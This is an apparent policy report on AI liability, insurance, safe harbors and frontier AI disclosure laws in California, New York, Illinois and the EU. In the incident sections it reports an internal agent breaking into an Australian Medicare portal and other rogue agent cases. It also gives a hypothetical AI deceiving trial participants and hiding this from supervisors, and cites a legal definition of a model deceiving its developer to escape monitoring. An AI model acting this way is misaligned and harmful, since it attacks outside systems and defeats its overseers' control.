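Liability works well when companies understand a risk better than officials do, and frontier developers know far more about their models than any agency does. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that even capable regulators would make some rules too strict and others too lax, whereas liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people with the best information. But Weil writes that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so the developers' advantage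 is smaller for the worst risks. Governments may also have information that developers lack, such as classified details about weapons or foreign hackers.

One reason to rely on liability for everyday harm is that large developers can pay for it. A large developer can easily compensate a customer for faulty code or an author for a copied book, but it might not be able to pay for the damage from an attack that shuts down a national power grid.

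The weakest point of liability for AI is that victims may not sue. A hospital that is attacked may never learn which model the attacker used, and people who each lose a little may not find a lawsuit worthwhile. Some harm has no legal remedy. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from them, and OpenAI responds to the competition by releasing a dangerous system too early. No court would hold Meta responsible. Where victims sue only some of the time, Shavell would raise the damages by dividing the harm by the chance of liability. If only one victim in four could identify the developer, damages would be four times the harm, and the developer would be less likely to be able to afford them.

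Lawsuits have an administrative cost advantage over regulation, because courts do nothing until harm occurs, while a regulator needs staff every year. But each case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The advantage is also smaller for frontier AI than for driving, because a regulator would watch only a handful of companies instead of millions of motorists.

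Shavell found that the American system roughly followed these factors, using lawsuits for typical accidents and regulation for major hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI produces both kinds of risk. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), neither method is good enough alone, because regulators know too little and companies may escape suits or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better because safety rules constrain companies that wouldn't be deterred by a judgment they couldn't pay, and lawsuits can address dangers the regulator overlooked.

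### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. This reduces the expected harm by 1.5% of $100 billion, or $1.5 billion. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2000) calls such a precaution cost-justified because it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

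If the developer is worth only $20 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss falls by 1.5% of $20 billion, or $0.3 billion, so a developer that thinks only about money will not spend the $1 billion. The same calculation for other sums shows how much a company must have at stake before it acts:

| What the company could lose | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth $1 billion to the company? |
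|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $0.03 billion | No |
| $20 billion | $0.3 billion | No |
| $40 billion | $0.6 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |

Under strict liability, the precaution is worth its cost only to a company with more than about $67 billion to lose. Under negligence, the threshold is $50 billion, because a company that takes the precaution escapes liability and avoids the full 2% expected loss. Replacing negligence with strict liability would therefore not solve this problem, and would make it slightly worse, because companies with between $50 billion and $67 billion to lose would no longer have a financial reason to take the precaution.

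Some frontier developers are large enough to pass the test. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers had much less, and many of their assets, such as algorithms and skilled staff, would be worth little in a bankruptcy. These figures date quickly, and Anthropic's revenue has already grown far beyond the roughly $2 billion a year that Trout gave. But revenue is not money set aside for victims, and even the largest companies could not pay for a disaster that cost trillions.

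### Damages for near misses

Weil's plan for repairing liability is the most ambitious, combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's loss. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability because they can cause great harm even when people are careful. Weil adds that courts would find strict liability easier to apply to AI than negligence, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

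The punitive damages address harm that no company could pay for. Weil argues that courts should charge a company for the risk of such a catastrophe beforehand, when a smaller accident shows that its system could have caused one. In a hypothetical case, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

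American courts would resist such an award. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil concedes that plaintiffs could rarely prove either in AI cases. The extra payment in the example is also 200 times the ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution. Weil believes state courts or legislatures could change the rule on malice, but a legislature can't remove a constitutional limit.

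The jury would also need to estimate the 0.2%. Weil argues that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least has a real failure to study. This is a good answer to people who prefer advance rules, because officials must write those with less information. But the award is proportional to the estimate, so a jury that believed 0.4% would award another $2 billion on the same evidence.

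Some dangerous systems may also give no warning. A charge of $2 billion covers the whole risk only if every such system causes a near miss. If only one in ten does, Shavell's multiplier raises the charge to $20 billion, which would bankrupt the developer in the earlier example. Companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong forum discussion, and would base punitive damages mainly on accidents whose prevention also reduces the larger danger. Courts would then need to know how closely the two risks are connected, which is harder to estimate than either risk alone.

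### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a developer pay part of the cost of a disaster before it happens. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion in the earlier example would charge at least $2 billion for the 2% risk. If the developer took the precaution, the fair price would fall to $0.5 billion, saving the developer more than the precaution cost. A developer with $20 billion would never buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of the cover would protect other people, so the law would have to require it. Weil favours insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, published by the legal research institute LawAI, recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI.

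But nobody sells a $100 billion policy, and Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for a single company at about $20 billion. Even if the developer bought that much cover and still had its own $20 billion at risk, the precaution would save it only $0.6 billion. Insurance would give a start-up with few assets a much stronger incentive to take precautions. Trout similarly concludes that insurance should make smaller developers more careful but can do little to correct the asset limit for the largest ones.

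Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, makes a different case for compulsory insurance. Apart from having limited assets, developers may take too little care because they race for customers, gain only part of the benefit from safety research that rivals can copy, and tend to have overconfident founders. An insurer with a lot of money at risk can inspect them, refuse cover or demand precautions. But insurance also gives a company less reason to prevent accidents, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

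Trout reviews research on other industries to find out when that happens. Insurance appears to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse. Insurers put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones. Specialists do better than general insurers. Mutuals do especially well because their policyholders own them and so benefit directly from fewer accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its prices based on what it finds.

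Clear and strict liability also helps, because if a case depends on whether the company was careless, an insurer may find it cheaper to help its client hide evidence than to prevent harm. Trout cites research reporting that lawyers hired by cyber insurers hid damaging information. Insurance also works poorly for harm that appears decades later, harm with no clear cause and deliberate attacks. The exception for deliberate attacks matters for AI because terrorism and hacking are among the main reasons to worry about frontier models.

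These findings lead Trout to reject requiring many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover each. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would forbid both the exclusions and the captives. Insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover if they did not.

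A $2 billion policy changes the price of the $1 billion precaution by only $30 million, so the plan depends almost entirely on the insurer's inspections and conditions. Insurers would have to understand risks that developers don't, and insurers have a mixed record with new dangers. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but business-interruption insurers had not and suffered heavy losses. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger only if they have identified it.

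Trout and Weil disagree about whether nuclear power is a good model for AI liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their liability. Trout would accept a high limit because it lowers premiums, and expects that beyond a certain point more liability would do little to make companies more careful. Weil rejects a limit because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas AI developers still have to discover how to make their systems safe and need a reason to keep looking. In the asset example, a limit below $67 billion would remove the reason to buy the precaution, even for a company that could pay for the whole disaster.

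### A safe harbor for best practice

A safe harbor gives legal protection to a company that meets a stated standard. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, said in May 2026 that he was introducing a bill to create one for frontier models. He writes in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026) that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would identify the industry's best practices for each kind of risk, such as cybersecurity. A company whose model met them would be shielded from liability under state law for that risk. CAISI would raise the standard as the best companies improved, so other companies would have to catch up to stay protected.

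Fixed rules can become outdated within months. This approach avoids that problem, and it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. But a company will pay for a precaution only if the protection it gets in return is worth more than the precaution costs. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion expects to lose 2%, or $0.4 billion, so protection from lawsuits would not persuade it to spend $1 billion. Liccardo also expects companies to value relief from conflicting state laws and an advantage over less safe rivals. Those benefits may be larger, but nobody has measured them.

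A standard based on the best current practice may also be too low. If no company knows how to prevent a kind of accident, the best one still receives protection and the victims bear the loss. Liccardo argues that testing can't reliably show how a model will behave, yet his plan depends on CAISI judging which models are safest.

Other proposals offer developers narrower protection or attach different conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from liability only when a user misuses a model, so they would remain liable for harm from their own use of it. Ball also considers a weaker version, a presumption in the developer's favour that a victim could overturn with evidence. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers that are open about their training data and evaluation methods, according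 to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Disclosure is easier to check than safety, but a company could disclose a dangerous practice and keep its protection. A House Democrat's draft bill would instead make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### How AI lawsuits have fared

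The best-known cases about physical harm involve teenagers who used chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

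The settlements gave the families a result without a trial, but no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the death or what a careful developer would have done. Other companies therefore learned less than they would have from a judgment. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, although regulators and members of Congress were also pressing the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his death.

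Plaintiffs have done best where the law sets the damages and the company's own records show what it did. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That year a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The journalist who received the false statement had not believed it, and Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered a loss.

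None of these cases tested liability for a catastrophe. The victims knew which product was involved, and the defendants could afford to settle. A break-in at a hospital would raise harder questions about who used which model and whether the developer could have prevented it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make liability easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. It lets individuals claim for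 death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but a hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.

### Drug laws written after deaths

Disasters can also produce new laws, and American drug regulation is a well-documented example. A 1906 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act against mislabelled or contaminated medicines, but it did not require companies to test drugs before selling them. Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933. The FDA exhibited dangerous products in what journalists called the "Chamber of Horrors", but the bill made little progress for more than four years.

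In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had checked the product's taste and appearance but not its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Carol Ballentine of the FDA reports in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) that inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons made, so a few gallons caused all the deaths. The FDA could seize the rest only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The company paid a fine of $26,100, or roughly $250 for each death.

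President Roosevelt signed a law in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. It required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Congress added this requirement because of the deaths, which also made the law more likely to pass.

The 1938 law later protected Americans from a worse disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began selling in 1957, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children around the world. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. The drug never reached the American market, but the company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials,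 and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and by the summer of 1962 opponents had weakened his bill. In July a newspaper published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, and by October Congress had passed a much stronger law. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could sell it only after the FDA had actively approved it. They also had to get patients' consent to trials, with some exceptions.

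This history supports the view that laws written after disasters are better informed. The deaths of 1937 showed which safeguard was missing, and the remedy was precise enough to stop thalidomide 23 years later. Disasters also overcome political resistance. Before the deaths, years of warnings had led to draft bills and hearings, but a strong law lacked the votes to pass. Similarly, Congress overhauled auditing only after the energy company Enron collapsed.

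The 1962 law matched the disaster behind it less closely. Its main new requirement was proof that drugs worked, but thalidomide's problem was safety, and the existing safety review had already kept it off the market. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962 and concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. Critics point out that the number had begun to fall earlier. The requirement did address a real problem, since a later review found more than 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products ineffective. Kefauver's hearings had already produced evidence of that problem, so haste doesn't explain the mismatch well. Congress used the public's alarm to pass a reform it had been considering for other reasons.

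The stronger objection is that laws passed after a disaster come too late. In 1937 the inspectors traced and recovered nearly all the bottles, which limited deaths while Congress debated. Nobody could recover a dangerous model whose weights were already on thousands of computers. Congress also managed to pass the law in eight months only because reformers had already spent more than four years on a bill it could amend. A government that plans to pass AI laws after a disaster would still need to draft them beforehand.

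## Who is covered by advance rules and what they must report

American states have drafted their frontier AI laws before any disaster and have chosen to require disclosure, the mildest advance duty that binds a company. Three states use nearly the same words to define who must report and what they must reveal. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act in December. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Union's AI Act is older than all three and covers many more models.

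### Who falls under each law

SB 53 sets two thresholds, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

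New York's original bill instead covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), and prohibited them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the amendment in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

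Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted a revenue test like California's. The amendment also dropped the ban on unsafe deployment, which was probably the more important change. The ban would have required New York to judge whether a model was safe enough to release, but under the amended law the state mostly checks whether the company has published its plans and followed them. Illinois copied both of California's thresholds.

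The AI Act has no revenue test. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk" and imposes further duties. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

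### What a covered company must reveal

The main document required by the state laws is the safety framework. California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that it must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives the state slightly more reason to reject a vague document. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

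All three states require a company to issue a transparency report when it releases a new model. A small frontier developer's report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

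Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and are the only regular reports on models that the public can't yet use.

New York and Illinois add a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement, naming its main owners and contacts, and paying its share of the law's administrative costs. Registration is weaker than licensing because neither state has to approve the model.

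| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Model threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk |
| Revenue test for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
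| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI-specific whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | General EU directive applies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

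European companies won a delay to the rules on high-risk uses, but the duties on general-purpose models remain in place. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Companies may sign a code of practice to help show compliance, though Meta refused. The code implements these duties through a safety framework and a report for each model.

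Illinois goes beyond the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor will check whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements.

California's special whistleblower rules cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments. An engineer on another team who noticed a dangerous shortcut would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. If covered employees show in court that their disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it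 would have dismissed them anyway. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but does not mention journalists. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general labour law.

European and state fines differ far more than the duties do. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The states' fines for failing to report or publish apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law in all three states without risking those fines.

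### One developer under four laws

A hypothetical company with $300 million in revenue has trained a model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it in America and Europe. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software.

The company has no obligations under SB 53. Its model used half the computing power that defines a frontier model, so the company is not a frontier developer and the revenue test does not apply. The result is the same in New York and Illinois. In Europe the model used five times the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million, because that is higher than 3 per cent of the company's revenue, which is $9 million.

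Changing the company's size shows how the two tests interact:

| Training compute | Revenue | Duties in the three states | Duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | $300 million | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| 5 × 10^25 | $600 million | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Short transparency report and incident reports | Systemic-risk duties |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $600 million | Full duties, including a safety framework | Systemic-risk duties |

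Doubling the company's revenue makes no difference under the state rules unless it also trains a larger model. None of the rows in the table depends on whether the model can hack into a hospital's computer systems.

### How compute thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the imagined company's model would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP eight months earlier.

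The 10^26 figure dates from President Biden's order of October 2023, about 38 months ago. If the trend had continued, a developer could now match a 10^26 model of that time with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold, and the imagined model would be equivalent to one trained with more than 10^27 FLOP in 2023. The trend may have changed since, and it concerns how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they hack. Even at the slow end of the estimate, with the compute needed halving every 14 months, the imagined model would be equivalent to one trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, three times the states' threshold.

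A fixed threshold can also become too low. If computing power grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Anderljung and Korinek cite, then after three years a model just above a threshold set at the original frontier would have about one seventy-fourth of the computing power of the largest model. A law written for companies at the frontier would then also cover companies far behind it.

Lawmakers can't correct both errors by moving the threshold. Raising it exempts companies that have fallen behind, but also more efficient developers with dangerous models, and lowering it covers both groups. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Commission can change the European threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states.

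ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law, would have a regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by their abilities. That definition would cover the imagined company if its model were good enough at hacking. But the company would have to train and test the model to find out whether the law applied, and California tells its officials to prefer definitions that a company can apply beforehand. A practical compromise is to keep a compute threshold for automatic coverage and let officials add a model below it when tests show a dangerous ability, as the AI Act already allows.

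### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover companies that spend above a certain amount on AI, and regulate their conduct as a whole. They suggest a threshold such as $1 billion a year in AI research and development. This would cover the companies most likely to produce new dangers, however efficiently they trained any one model, and exempt start-ups.

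The stronger reason for this approach is that much of the danger comes from how a company works. Weak security can let a thief copy the weights, and staff can give an internal agent too much access before anyone decides to release it. A company also updates its models continually and combines them with other software, so officials may find it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, while the company and its managers are easier to identify.

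California's SB 53 already combines company-based and model-based rules. Its framework and internal-use reports concern the company's conduct, but the law applies only to companies that train a model above the threshold. ARI's proposal would also combine the two, covering companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better measure than revenue for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing. Such a laboratory could train the largest model in the world and still escape SB 53's full duties, which depend on revenue.

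The imagined company would probably fall outside a $1 billion spending test, just as it falls outside SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately accept that gap because they expect the newest dangers to appear first at the largest companies. This is plausible for dangers nobody has seen before, but less convincing for abilities that smaller companies can reproduce a year or two later. A hospital would suffer the same harm whatever the developer's budget.

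### From detection to government response

Several things must happen before an incident report protects anyone. Somebody at the company must notice that a model has misbehaved, usually by searching records of its actions. Staff must then decide whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident, report it to the right office and preserve the evidence. Officials must read and check the report, warn anyone in danger and decide whether to do more.

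California's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts:

- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk leads to harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

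A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Most of the definition's four parts therefore require someone to have been hurt. Only the last part covers a near miss, and only if the model deceived its developer. New York and Illinois use the same four parts.

California requires a developer to report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

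After a developer reports an incident, California's office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. The statute does not require the office to warn victims or give it the power to order the developer to fix anything. A developer may satisfy the incident rules by following an equivalent federal requirement if the state has designated one, but in New York it must still send the state a copy of each report.

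### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list shows that misbehaviour was more than an isolated accident, but not how common it was, because OpenAI chose what to publish and a less thorough search would have produced a shorter list.

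The case that drew the most attention involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. Someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public files.

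OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

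Services Australia staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily sweep of the inbox on a Friday afternoon. They began to check it the following Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took the other nine to pass the report to that office. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because such a deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident. A company that rarely searches its records may never discover one, so a reporting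 duty needs to come with a duty to monitor.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed. It also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

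### Which law would have required notice

On the published facts, none of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Only SB 53 was in force. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent attacked an outside portal without, as far as the documents show, deceiving OpenAI. The New York and Illinois laws would not require a report of such a breach in 2027 either, because they share SB 53's definition.

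The AI Act comes closer to requiring a report. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether OpenAI, which signed the code, had to report. It could argue that a breach without patient data was not serious, and that an internal agent tested outside Europe was not a model on the European market.

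If the breach had qualified under each law, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the deadlines would have been:

| Law | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, if in force | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, if in force | 15 August | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
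| EU code of practice | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |

Every deadline falls before 10 September, but none of the reports would have gone to Australia. California's statute does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which officials may forward a report. A rule requiring the developer to warn the owner of the affected system directly would have helped Services Australia more than a shorter deadline in California or the EU.

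SB 53 had already failed to cover the Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, made this request in August. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by then, but the company did not tell Services Australia for almost three more weeks.

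In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revives parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Australian government intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

Lawmakers could fix this by counting any unauthorised access to an outside system as an incident, even if it harms nobody. But a company that reviews billions of runs might then have to report thousands of trivial attempts, and an office with a small staff could miss the serious ones, much as Services Australia missed an email. To reduce that risk, lawmakers could ask for immediate reports of successful break-ins and a quarterly count of failed attempts. Together, these would also provide the total that OpenAI's list of 19 cases lacks.

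### What is known about compliance

The public knows little about how well companies have followed SB 53 in its first year. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general don't have to produce their first annual reports until 1 January 2027, and those will contain anonymised totals. An outsider can check whether a company has posted a framework and a transparency report, but not whether it has reported every incident.

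Compliance can be hard to judge even when a company has published its framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to make its promises vague.

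A company that complies with SB 53 may still be unsafe, because it defines its own threshold for restricting a model. Suppose one developer restricts a model once it can break into a practice network resembling a hospital's, and another only once a model can shut down a national power grid. Both comply if they publish their thresholds and follow them, so the second could legally release a model that can break into hospitals.

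ARI distinguishes compliance assessments, which check whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assessments, which check whether the framework is good enough. Current state laws provide for the first, and Illinois's audits will strengthen it, but none sets a minimum standard for the second. ARI would have the federal government set minimum standards for each kind of danger and require thresholds based on a model's behaviour or test results. Published frameworks are still useful for this, because officials can compare them and turn the best commitments into a common standard. Setting a standard is difficult because someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that disclosure laws let legislators avoid.

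### What early rules cost

Opponents of advance rules often point to Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones. Using a model of demand, it estimated that the missing apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third.

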